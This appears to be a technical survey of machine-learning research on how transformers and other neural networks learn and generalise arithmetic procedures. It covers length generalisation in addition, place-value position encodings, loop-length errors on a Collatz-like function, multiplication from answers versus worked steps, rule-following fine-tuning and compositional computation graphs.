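Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide addition into two tasks, finding the right digits and adding them. Adding is easier because it needs only the 200 unit steps. When they gave eleven-digit sums to networks trained on ten-digit sums, the networks often summed digits next to the correct ones.

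To help models add longer numbers than they were trained on, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* marks each digit's place with a letter, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. It combines these index hints with reversed digits, a flexible relative position encoding called FIRE, and random gaps in the position numbers, which train the network on high positions even when inputs are short. The models were trained on sums of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

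The other runs often did much worse. All ten used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed, the number that determines a model's random starting parameters. All were perfect up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) report a range from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

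Several rules evidently fit all sums of up to 40 digits, and which one a network learns depends on chance. This is the "quus" problem in practice, and no test within the trained lengths can show which rule the network has learned. Training on longer sums makes a general rule more likely. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on up to 10 digits couldn't add longer numbers, but those trained on up to 20 digits could add numbers of up to 25 digits, those trained on 30 reached 45, and those trained on 40 reached 100. More parameters didn't reliably help. A network with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than one with 268 million.

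When runs that generalised made errors on 100-digit sums, over 90% of the errors were a single wrong digit. Errors were about as common with a carry as without. These look like occasional slips by a network that otherwise follows the procedure. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that even occasional errors show a lack of understanding, because a child who understands addition doesn't sometimes answer 5 to 2 + 2. On this view, a model with 95% accuracy has failed to understand addition at all.

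That standard is hard to apply to long sums. A 100-digit sum repeats the unit step 100 times, so a network that gets 95% of such sums right makes only about one mistake in 2,000 digits, if its mistakes are independent. The way accuracy declines with length is more informative. If the rate of mistakes per digit stayed constant, accuracy would fall from 95% at 100 digits to about 90% at 200. A collapse just past the trained length, as with absolute positions, is a sign that the network never learned a general control structure.

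### Numbering digits by place value

Two groups independently found a more direct way to line up the digits. They give digits with the same place value the same position number, instead of numbering tokens from the start of the sequence. The network can then match digits by their position numbers, however long the sum is.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, illustrate the method with 653 + 49 = 702. They add zeros so that both numbers have the same length, and reverse the answer:

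| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 have position 7. The starting number, 6 here, is random during training.

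McLeish and colleagues call their version Abacus embeddings. They write every number in reverse, without adding zeros, and count digit positions from the units digit. The count starts at 1 in testing but at a random number from 1 to 100 in training, because a network can't use a position number that it hasn't trained on. For a 20-digit number, a count that starts at 100 ends at 119, so short sums train the network on positions it will need for long ones.

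The best networks trained on 20 million sums of up to 20 digits got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right. When the random starting position could be as high as 101, training covered positions up to 120, and five networks scored at least 95% on 120-digit sums. The length of sum the method can handle therefore depends on the highest starting position, which the researchers choose. With a higher limit and longer training sums, networks could handle sums 6.8 times as long as those in training, though they did poorly on the highest positions because these rarely came up in training.

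Cho and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to 30 digits and got a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 200 digits, the longest that their position numbers allowed. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for sums of up to 70 digits, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135. Single-layer networks could do this. Six-layer networks did slightly worse, perhaps because larger networks more easily learn shortcuts that work only within the trained lengths.

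One of their comparisons shows that new positions are only part of the problem. They trained networks with ordinary position numbers that began at a random point, so that training covered every position in the test. The networks still generalised poorly to longer sums. Practising with every position number isn't enough if the network still has to work out which digits match.

### More numbers to add, and longer products

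Numbering digits by place value doesn't always help with other kinds of length. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits. Networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 68.6% of lists correctly when the numbers had up to 30 digits, but only 9.7% when the lists had up to 30 numbers instead. That was less than half the score with FIRE. Abacus encodes where a digit is within its number but not which number it belongs to. In multiplication, networks with Abacus were nearly perfect only up to 15 digits, the longest numbers they were trained on.

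The position-coupling group deals with both problems in a second paper, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024). They trained networks to add as many as ten numbers of up to ten digits each and to write out a running total after each one. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, with the digits of each total reversed. Every digit has two position numbers, one for its place value and one for which number in the list it belongs to. At each step, the network only has to add the next number to the latest total.

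The best design, a small two-layer network, had a median accuracy of at least 90% on every combination of up to 30 numbers and up to 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy on them means about one wrong token in 10,000. The six-layer baseline network got at least 67.8%.

Both the running totals and the position numbers were necessary. Without running totals, accuracy outside the trained range was close to zero. With running totals but other position encodings, the networks could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits each.

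For multiplication, each digit needed three position numbers, and the networks had to write out their steps in two stages, first the partial products and then their running total. After training on factors of up to ten digits, the networks multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only for tasks whose structure is known in advance.

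### Length learned from a related task

A network can also learn the missing alignment from other training. Cai, Lee and colleagues (*Extrapolation by Association*, 2025) trained small transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits. They used rotary position encoding, a common choice in language models, and gave no hints about place value. Networks trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. Networks also trained on subtraction with up to 32 digits could often add numbers of about that length.

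The same happened when the second task was a part of addition. In one experiment, the networks learned to add columns without carrying and to mark where carries occur, both with up to 32 digits, but they saw the two combined only in shorter sums.

Cai and colleagues also tried a second task in the same format that only required copying the first number, and addition did not improve beyond 16 digits. Seeing long inputs was therefore not enough, and the second task apparently has to involve similar operations on the same digits. Transfer worked best when neither task's maximum length was more than about twice the other's. It again depended on the seed, as only some of five runs with different starting parameters but otherwise identical training generalised.

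These results mean that "trained on the concept with different numbers" can include training on a related operation. A network may be able to add 30-digit numbers because it has been trained to subtract 30-digit numbers, even though it has never added any that long.

### What fails first in a very small model

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* examines how small networks fail at addition. Its one- and two-layer networks were trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they saw every single-digit step. A one-layer network with ordinary position encodings got 92% of these sums right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were padded to a three-digit layout.

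Simplified versions of position coupling and Abacus did not solve this problem. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44%, but the networks still got every true three-digit sum wrong in the simplest test, which has no carry into the hundreds.

The second obstacle was the meaning of the hundreds digit. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and only shows whether there was a carry from the tens. The networks had learned to treat it that way, and in three-digit sums they strongly favoured the digit that signalled a carry over the correct one. Extra examples aimed at this error reversed the preference, while the same amount of extra ordinary training did not. Even then, only 2.5% to 4.5% of the answers were completely right, because the networks now often got the leading digits right but the tens and units wrong.

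Training on examples of the last digits together with the correct leading digits raised accuracy to 54–70%, compared with 31–42% for a control group. When the two-layer version got the leading digits right, nearly all its remaining errors were in the tens digit. A final round of targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

These networks are tiny, and two-digit sums are an unusually poor basis for learning what a hundreds column does. Training on numbers with ten or more digits includes many columns that both receive and pass on carries. But the experiment shows that a network can learn all 200 unit steps and still combine them wrongly, and that better alignment doesn't necessarily correct this.

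### Exact procedures from short demonstrations

The networks that generalise to the longest numbers are not transformers. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks that work on an unlimited grid, much as a person works on squared paper. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. It learns from recordings of a hand-written program that does school arithmetic in this way. The recordings show what the program reads and writes and where it moves, but not its internal state, such as whether it is carrying a 1.

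After training on 250 recordings of decimal addition with numbers of up to three digits, the best networks added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest in the test, without a single wrong step. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of 9s takes more than 50 million steps. For decimal multiplication, the best networks trained on 10,000 recordings with numbers of up to five digits and could then multiply 1,000-digit numbers. Not every training run succeeded, and longer training didn't always help.

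The tests included every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, because random tests seldom contain the long chains of carries that expose failures on such regular numbers. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), an earlier version of this work, discusses the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that learned binary arithmetic from problems and answers alone. After training on 20 digits, it could handle random numbers of 2,000 digits, but it failed on some highly regular numbers with only a few digits.

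Testing cannot rule out failures on numbers longer than those tested, so Papazov and colleagues extracted small tables of states and transitions from the trained networks and proved that the tables add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers checked them. The proofs apply to the networks themselves only if the networks' internal values stay close enough to the states in the tables, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

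The researchers also built faulty binary controllers that reproduce every possible recording within the trained lengths but stop too early on longer numbers, so the training data did not rule out a wrong procedure. Training still found a correct procedure in most runs of one type of network, even when the network was large enough to contain the faulty version. The networks' inductive bias favoured the general rule, but the researchers don't yet know its source.

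The grid largely removes the alignment problem, because the network never has to look up a digit by its position. A longer number only requires more of the same kinds of moves. The recordings also show those moves, so the network only has to infer the hidden state behind them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a neural network can learn an exact procedure from short numbers, but weak evidence about a transformer trained only on problems and answers.

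### Missing alignment or a missing part of the procedure?

The results so far differ in how much help the networks received:

| Work | Task | Trained on | Reached | Main help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Addition | 5 digits | 15 digits (98.3%) | Relative positions |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Multiplication by a three-digit number | 5 digits | 35 digits (nearly 100%) | 50 long examples |
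| Zhou and colleagues | Addition | 40 digits | 100 digits (over 98%, best of ten runs) | Letters for place value |
| McLeish and colleagues | Addition | 20 digits | 120 digits (at least 95%) | Place-value numbering |
| Cho and colleagues | Addition of two numbers | 30 digits | 200 digits (over 95%) | Place-value numbering |
| Cho and colleagues | Addition of many numbers | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits (at least 90%) | Running totals and two numberings |
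| Cai and colleagues | Addition | 16 digits | About 32 digits in successful runs | A related task with 32 digits |
| Papazov and colleagues | Addition | 3 digits | 5,000 digits (no errors found) | Recordings of every move |

One reading is that the networks had learned the concept of addition and lacked only a way to handle positions. Several results support this. Networks that failed on eleven-digit numbers were often adding the wrong digits, and networks with absolute positions failed even when no carrying was needed. Numbering digits by place value gives a network no information about what 7 + 8 is, yet it let networks add numbers several times longer than they otherwise could. Fifty products of long numbers would also be far too few to teach multiplication to a network that had learned nothing useful from short ones.

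The hints may instead supply part of the procedure. A person doing column addition starts by lining up the digits by place value. With position coupling, the researchers' code does this before the network receives the sum. Cho and colleagues say they want to "inject the known structure of a task into a Transformer". Each new task also needed a new design, with one position number per digit for two-number addition, two for adding a list and three for multiplication. If the networks had learned the concept and only had trouble with positions, one general fix might have been enough.

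A defender of the first reading can reply that ordinary position numbers aren't neutral either, because they give matching digits unrelated numbers. Squared paper helps a pupil keep columns straight, but the pupil still has to decide which digits go in which column.

On both readings, the networks clearly learned the unit steps from short sums and applied them to longer ones. The readings differ on whether the networks were supposed to learn alignment, which means matching up the digits of two numbers. If a procedure includes its control structure, alignment is part of it, and the second reading better describes the networks with place-value hints. Those networks learned to add digits, pass on carries and continue to the next place, but they did not learn alignment.

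The first reading is still right that the missing part is specific and that a transformer can learn it. Networks that were also trained on long subtraction learned enough from it to add longer numbers, without any place-value hints. This could also happen in large language models, whose training text contains long numbers in many settings other than sums. Cai and colleagues found some evidence for it using SmolLM-360M, a small open language model. They took versions saved at different stages of its training on ordinary text and code, and fine-tuned each on short reversed sums. None could do the task before fine-tuning, but versions that had been trained on more text did better afterwards on sums longer than those in the fine-tuning data.

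## Training on worked steps or on answers alone

Most of the transformers in the length experiments learned from problems and answers alone. A network trained this way has to infer both the unit steps of a procedure and its control structure. Worked steps put some of that information into the training text.

### A function with two hidden loops

Column addition repeats its unit step once per digit, so the length of the numbers gives away the number of repeats. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, chose a function that hides it. They call it the long Collatz step, and it takes an odd number through two loops:

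1. While the number n is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2. This is an up-step.
2. While the number is even, halve it.

The answer is the odd number at the end of the second loop. For n = 27, the first up-step gives (81 + 1)/2 = 41. Since 41 is odd, a second up-step gives (123 + 1)/2 = 62. Halving 62 gives 31, which is odd, so the answer is 31.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 small transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Each network read the digits of a random odd number up to a trillion and had to write the digits of the answer directly. The roughly 300 million training pairs covered only about one in 1,700 of these odd numbers, so almost all of the 100,000 test numbers were new.

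Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. It was above 80% for every even base and below 80% for most odd bases. The scores clustered around a few values. For example, eight bases ended at 55% to 56% and eleven at 70% to 71%. During training, accuracy jumped from one of these levels to the next rather than rising smoothly.

The levels correspond to loop lengths, which depend on how a number ends in binary. In binary, 27 is 11011, and the two 1s at the end mean two up-steps. Charton and Narayanan proved that the ending also determines the number of halvings, though by a less obvious rule. All numbers with the same two loop lengths therefore share a binary ending, and the networks learned one such class after another. These are the four most common classes:

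| Binary ending | Up-steps | Halvings | Share of odd numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 17 → 13 |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 27 → 31 |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 13 → 5 |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% | 7 → 13 |

A network got over 95% of the numbers right in each class it had learned, and less than 1% in any other. The base-3 network learned only the first class, which explains its score of 25%. The base-11 network learned the first two and scored 37%. Networks that learned all four scored about 56%.

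### Right arithmetic, wrong loop length

In over 90% of failures, the networks did the arithmetic correctly but repeated steps the wrong number of times. The base-11 network, for instance, never learned to halve more than once. The correct path from 13 is 20, 10, 5, so a network that halves only once answers 10. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two. When a number needed more up-steps than a network had learned, its answer was usually the result of taking the most up-steps it had learned and then halving once.

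Even the best networks had this limit. The base-24 network made only 243 errors on the 100,000 test numbers, but it failed on every number with eleven or more up-steps. About one odd number in 1,000 has that many, so the training data must have contained nearly 300,000 such numbers.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the difficulty lies in the loops, not the arithmetic. A network trained on the concept with different numbers can therefore handle new numbers only if they need loop lengths it has learned. A network that has learned the class of 27 can handle almost any of the 60 billion or so numbers in that class, nearly all of them new. But it fails on a number that needs one more up-step than it has learned, even though the two operations are the same.

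The errors don't show that the networks run a loop. For fixed loop lengths, the calculation reduces to a formula. With two up-steps and one halving, the answer is (9(n + 1)/4 − 1)/2, which gives 31 for n = 27. A network could have learned a separate formula for each class, plus a way to choose between them. Charton and Narayanan compared only inputs and outputs, so they can't rule this out. They note, however, that a network got the arithmetic right as soon as it learned a new class, as if it already had a general template and only had to learn when to apply it.

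Results on simpler versions of the task suggest that the obstacle is choosing the loop lengths. When the networks only had to complete the first loop, accuracy still rose in jumps, now to 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on. When they only had to state the two loop lengths, most did worse than on the full task. The odd-base networks always answered "one and one", which is right for 25% of numbers. Only the networks using bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 reached 100%, and in those bases the binary ending is easy to read from the last digits.

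It is unclear how the odd-base networks recognise binary endings. They probably don't convert the number to binary, because when Charton and Narayanan trained networks to convert numbers between bases, only 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy.

The researchers also included more numbers with long first loops, up to 16 up-steps. Accuracy in the odd bases fell to about zero. In base 24 it rose from 99.7% to 100%, but this is weak evidence that the model learned a general loop, because only about one odd number in 65,000 needs more than 16 up-steps.

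Answer-only training is similarly limited on tasks without arithmetic. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) trained language models on inputs and labels for tasks such as parity, where the model must decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. On strings of length 100, accuracy stayed close to chance whether the models were trained from scratch or fine-tuned. The paper attributes this to memorisation tied to particular lengths.

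### Why products are hard to learn from answers

The school method for multiplying two four-digit numbers always multiplies sixteen pairs of digits, so a network doesn't have to work out how many steps to take. Yet in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the networks trained on answers alone got only about 1% right even on the 80,800 problems they had trained on, so their failure can't be due to unfamiliar numbers.

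The networks did get about 81% of individual digits right. They wrote the units digit first. They quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, learned the third later, and never learned the four after it.

These middle digits depend on many digit products. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the units digit depends only on 1 × 5, the tens digit on three digit products, and the thousands digit on ten. The leading digit depends on all sixteen, but a rough estimate of the answer is usually enough to get it right. The middle digits have no such shortcut, so the network has to store many partial products. The paper calls this reliance on earlier results a long-range dependency.

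According to the paper, training led the networks to a partial solution that no small change to their parameters could improve. A network with 12 layers instead of two got stuck in the same way.

The two-layer network succeeded when its training began with worked steps and gradually removed them. For 8331 × 5015, the working consisted of the partial products 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000, with running totals in between. After each pass through the training data, the researchers deleted another eight tokens from the start of the working. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any working.

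In a different remedy, the researchers trained the network to predict both each digit of the answer and the total for that column, including the carry, without showing it any worked steps. Accuracy rose to 99%.

The failing networks had the same architecture as the successful ones, with two layers and four attention heads in each layer. The architecture could therefore carry out the procedure, but the failing networks lacked training that led to it. This contradicts the UChicago Data Science Institute's claim that they lacked an architecture that could store and retrieve intermediate results.

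Training on answers alone does not always fail this badly. The same paper mentions a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites a study that raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9%. It did so by combining techniques, including reversed answers, more layers and training that moved from short to long numbers.

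### Multiplication on a grid

Wei disputes that long-range dependency is part of multiplication, and argues that it arises because researchers write the numbers in a line and ask for the answer all at once. When people do long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

To show this, Wei arranges two binary numbers along the sides of a grid. Each cell starts with the product of its two digits, which is 0 or 1. At every step, the values move diagonally towards a column of totals with one cell for each place value, and each total passes its carry to the next cell. Each cell's update depends only on the cell itself and its immediate neighbours.

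A network with just 321 parameters learned these rules from numbers of 2 to 6 bits (binary digits). It then made no errors on random test numbers of up to 4,096 bits, which have more than 1,200 decimal digits. Wei also trained transformers and Mamba, another design for processing sequences, on the same grid. They too predicted every step correctly in training, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to repeat the steps on larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading differently over a larger grid, so that patterns from small grids no longer fit.

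However, Wei trained the small network on individual steps, not on answers alone. Each example paired a random intermediate grid with the correct next grid. The starting grid also supplied all the digit products, already arranged by place value, and the network's design applies one rule everywhere in the grid, repeatedly, until nothing changes. Much of the control structure was therefore in place before training.

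Wei's result shows that the difficulty of learning multiplication depends on how researchers present it. Wei accepts that the difficulty remains for a language model that reads two numbers in a line and must answer at once, and describes the dependency as real for that set-up but not for multiplication itself.

### Two hundred long divisions

In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) used text describing work on a grid to teach long division to GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters. The model had to give the remainder, such as 6 for 1862 ÷ 16. An earlier transformer had scored below 40% on this task after training on 2 million questions and answers.

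Recchia fine-tuned GPT-Neo on only 200 demonstrations. Each one recorded how someone would work through a problem on squared paper, including what to write in which cell, which cell to look at next and what it contained. Short notes such as "carry the 1" explained some of the steps. The model then found the correct remainder for 81.8% of 500 new problems.

Recchia also tested what happened when the demonstrations contained less:

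| What the 200 examples contained | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 1.8% |
| What to write | 1.0% |
| What to write and where to look | 60.2% |
| What to write, where to look, and notes | 81.8% |

Intermediate results alone didn't help. The model improved only when the text also showed which digits each step used, which is part of the control structure. Some of the gain may have come from a separate script that kept track of the grid and corrected the model whenever it misreported a cell's contents. The script could do this only if the model wrote down which cell it was reading.

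Most of the remaining errors were in copying rather than in division. Of the 91 wrong answers, 44 were correct until the model copied out the final remainder. In another 13, the first error was in copying a number from one part of the grid to another, and in 12 the model miscopied the problem at the start. Only 18 began with a mistake in comparing or subtracting numbers.

These results show that a small model can apply a procedure to new numbers after very few examples. Each demonstration contains dozens of unit steps, so even 200 demonstrations provide thousands of steps to practise on. The results don't measure performance on longer numbers, because the test problems came from the same range as the training problems.

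### Good at each step, poor at the whole

Practising the steps separately is not enough to teach a model the whole procedure. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to multiply numbers of four to six digits by a single digit. They first trained it on four component tasks: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit by its position, and attaching a digit to the front of a number. It reached at least 99% accuracy on each.

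They then trained the model on 1,800 complete multiplications with every step written out. It got 42.1% of the test problems right. A model not trained on the component tasks got 13.5%, so the separate training helped.

But slips at the rates measured on the component tasks can't explain the low score. A five-digit number needs about five rounds of the four components. If errors were independent and as rare as in the separate tests, the model would get roughly 90% of such problems right. Most of the failures must therefore come from running the steps together in a long text, where the model has to keep track of the current digit, the carry and the partial result.

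### Spelling out the procedure in a prompt

A prompt can also supply a procedure without further training. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, three worked additions whose answers had at most five digits. With the most detailed prompt, the model's accuracy stayed nearly perfect on answers of up to 19 digits, the most that fitted into its input.

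The steps had to be detailed, since an ordinary scratchpad in the prompt gave very poor results. The researchers explain that a few worked columns fit more than one rule for carrying. In 182 + 376, the units column has 2 + 6 and no carry, while the tens column has 8 + 7 and a carry of 1. A model could conclude that a column produces a carry when its total is over 9, or that the tens column always produces one, so Kripke's problem arises again within a single example.

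Their "algorithmic prompt" therefore explains how each carry arises. At every step, the model copies out the digits it hasn't used yet and takes the last one, so it doesn't have to find a digit by its position, and the instruction stays the same however long the number is.

To check that Codex was following the prompt and not just using what it had learned about addition in training, the researchers put errors into the examples. Accuracy fell slightly when a few steps were wrong and dropped to almost zero when every step contained an error, so the model evidently did follow the written steps. This shows that a prompt can supply a control structure. It doesn't show that a model can learn addition from three examples, because Codex could already add digits from its training.

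### Stating the rule at every step

Hu and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method, rule-following fine-tuning, after their scratchpad models had failed on unpractised steps such as 4 + 4 + 1. The input includes a short Python program for column addition. Before each step, the model quotes the line of the program that applies, then writes down how the variables change. With a scratchpad line such as "7+6+0=3", the model might have to infer that the 0 is a carry, whereas the quoted rule is explicitly to add the two digits and the carry.

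After fine-tuning on 100 sums with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of twelve-digit sums right. Llama-2-7B needed about 150,000 examples and reached 91.1% on nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% for the same model with a scratchpad.

GPT-3.5 can't have learned addition from 100 examples. They contain at most 500 columns, too few to guarantee that all 200 unit steps appear. Before fine-tuning, it could also already add 15-digit numbers in one go 46.2% of the time. The fine-tuning taught it to apply a program given in its input, and the program was still there during the test. This is easier than inferring the procedure from examples.

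The models always picked the right rule for the next step but sometimes made mistakes applying it. A typical mistake involved "pop", an operation that removes the last item from a list. Applied to the digits 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, it should remove only the final 7, but the models occasionally dropped the 3 as well. Such mistakes were more common with longer numbers, especially those with more than nine digits. As with Recchia's long divisions, the models had trouble handling the text that records the calculation.

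### Learning to keep count

Fine-tuning on a single task can't show whether a model has learned to follow rules in general. *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 88 tasks, most of them from the programming site LeetCode. All require a loop, such as going through a list of coin flips to find which side ends up on top. The researchers left out tasks with difficult individual steps, so that errors would mainly come from the length of the problem.

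They first trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on 76 of the tasks, with problems of length 1 to 15. They then fine-tuned each version on one of the 12 remaining tasks, using only lengths 1 to 5, and tested it on lengths of up to 30. The 32-billion-parameter version lost hardly any accuracy at length 30. The 7-billion-parameter version lost accuracy as length increased, but more slowly than the same model without the first stage of training.

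A major cause of the remaining errors was miscounting repeats. The models left a loop too early or kept repeating it until they ran out of space. Training on the 76 tasks made these counting errors much smaller, and the researchers suggest that the skill of keeping count carries over between tasks. The benefit remained when one task was tested with its rules in ordinary English instead of Python, so the models hadn't just learned to imitate particular lines of code.

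A model that writes out every pass of these loops can check after each one whether to stop, while Charton and Narayanan's networks had to work out both loop lengths in the long Collatz step without writing anything down. In both experiments, though, models could do the operations but got the number of repeats wrong.

The first stage included other tasks with lengths of up to 15, so the models had already trained on long problems. Cai and colleagues found a similar transfer from long subtractions to long additions, but here the models also did well at twice the longest length in any of their rule-following training.

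Instead of using a fixed list of tasks, *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) trains a single transformer on random programs in a small programming language, with every small step of their execution written out. It then tests the model on programs written by people. This test varies the procedure as well as the numbers, because each program combines the familiar operations and loops differently.

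## New combinations of familiar steps

A problem can be new even if its numbers are small and a model has been trained on every operation in it, because the operations may be arranged in a way that never occurred in training. Charton and Narayanan's networks failed on such problems when a number needed one more pass through a loop than they had learned. But a loop only repeats one operation, while most problems combine several, and the model has to work out which operation uses which result.

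### A calculation as a graph

To multiply 49 by 7, we start with 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34. Writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) draw calculations like this as computation graphs. Every number in the calculation is a point, and arrows lead to it from the numbers that produce it. For example, arrows run from 7 and 9 to 63, and from 28 and 6 to 34. The longest path, from 9 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343, has four arrows, so the graph has a depth of four. The graph's width is roughly the number of results that someone has to keep track of at once.

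A sub-graph is the part of the graph that leads up to one number. The sub-graph for 34 in 49 × 7 also occurs in 549 × 7, because both calculations begin with the same steps. Training on 549 × 7 therefore exposes a model to most of the steps in 49 × 7, even if 49 × 7 itself is not in the training data.

### Do correct answers depend on familiar sub-graphs?

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a certain size. It solved nearly all new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on problems with wider or deeper computation graphs. Training on worked steps didn't prevent this drop. Neither did training for much longer, at a cost of $50,000 with answers alone and $40,000 with worked steps, in the hope that the model would eventually generalise ("grokking").

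Dziri and colleagues then checked how often the sub-graphs in the model's working had occurred in training with the same digits. These sub-graphs had occurred significantly more often when the final answer was correct. The researchers conclude that the models mostly match patterns from training and don't learn a general way to combine steps.

This is only a correlation, as they acknowledge. Sub-graphs with few digits occur more often in training, but they are also easier to work out, so a model that really calculated could show the same pattern. Their error analysis is also ambiguous. Deep in the graph, most wrong numbers came from correct steps applied to wrong inputs, but any long calculation with one early mistake would look like this, whether or not the model knew the procedure.

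Correct answers with errors in the working are better evidence of memorisation. When the models correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, their working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. They must have got those answers at least partly by some means other than the working they wrote out.

Dziri and colleagues also prove that if each step has a fixed chance of going wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that a model rarely recovers from a mistake, which may not hold for a model that checks its work. In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Newer models got perfect scores in Mohsenvand's comparison, which rules out any fundamental limit at the sizes Dziri and colleagues tested.

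### Word problems with easy arithmetic

Larger products have deeper graphs but also more digits to line up. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Physics of Language Models* by training a transformer the size of GPT-2 from scratch on artificial word problems. Every number in these problems is a remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 = 7. There are only 529 possible additions, and as many subtractions and multiplications, so a small model can easily memorise them.

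A typical sentence is "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13." Other sentences define one quantity in terms of several others. The sentences are in random order and some are irrelevant, so the model must work out which quantities it needs and which to calculate first. The control structure therefore changes from problem to problem, whereas in column addition it is the same for every sum. The researchers also made sure that no solution pattern, meaning the sequence of operations without names and numbers, occurred in both training and testing.

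The model trained on problems with up to 15 operations solved 99.1% of new problems with exactly 15. It solved 91.8% of those with 20 operations and 76.8% of those with 23. Another model trained on up to 21 operations solved 94.4% of problems with 28 and 82.8% of those with 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The harder problems were about as long, in tokens, as the training problems, so unfamiliar token positions can't explain the decline.

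Occasional mistakes at a constant rate cannot explain the drop in accuracy on longer problems either. An accuracy of 99.1% on problems with 15 operations means about one mistake in 1,700 operations. At that rate, the model would have solved 98.6% of the problems with 23 operations. It had learned to arrange steps in ways it had never seen, but became less reliable as problems grew longer than those it was trained on.

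The model also left out almost every unnecessary calculation, so it must have worked out a good deal about which quantities it needed before it wrote the first step.

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, accepts this last finding but objects to most of the rest. Davis argues that the sentences are nonsense and all follow the same template. The arithmetic also keeps only remainders, so seven children with 20 cookies each would have two cookies between them. Real word problems use varied language and require common sense, such as knowing that a farmer who sells milk has less of it afterwards. Davis adds that a transformer trained only on these problems isn't a language model, and that the test problems differ from the training problems only in length.

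Davis is right that the experiment shows little about how language models handle real word problems. But it was designed to study reasoning separately from language and difficult arithmetic, and the uniform sentences help with that. Davis suggests describing the work as a study of transformers on systems of arithmetic constraints, and would not have objected to it under that description. The test problems need more steps than the training problems and arrange them in new patterns, but the kinds of step and the ways of linking them are the same. The result from Ye and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether a model can join two skills it has only practised separately.

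### The order in which a model learns the parts

Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Shattered Compositionality* that transformers learn the digits of a sum in the opposite order from people learning column addition, who start with the units. They trained a model with about 10 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The model learned to predict the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. It learned them in the same order when it had to write the units digit first.

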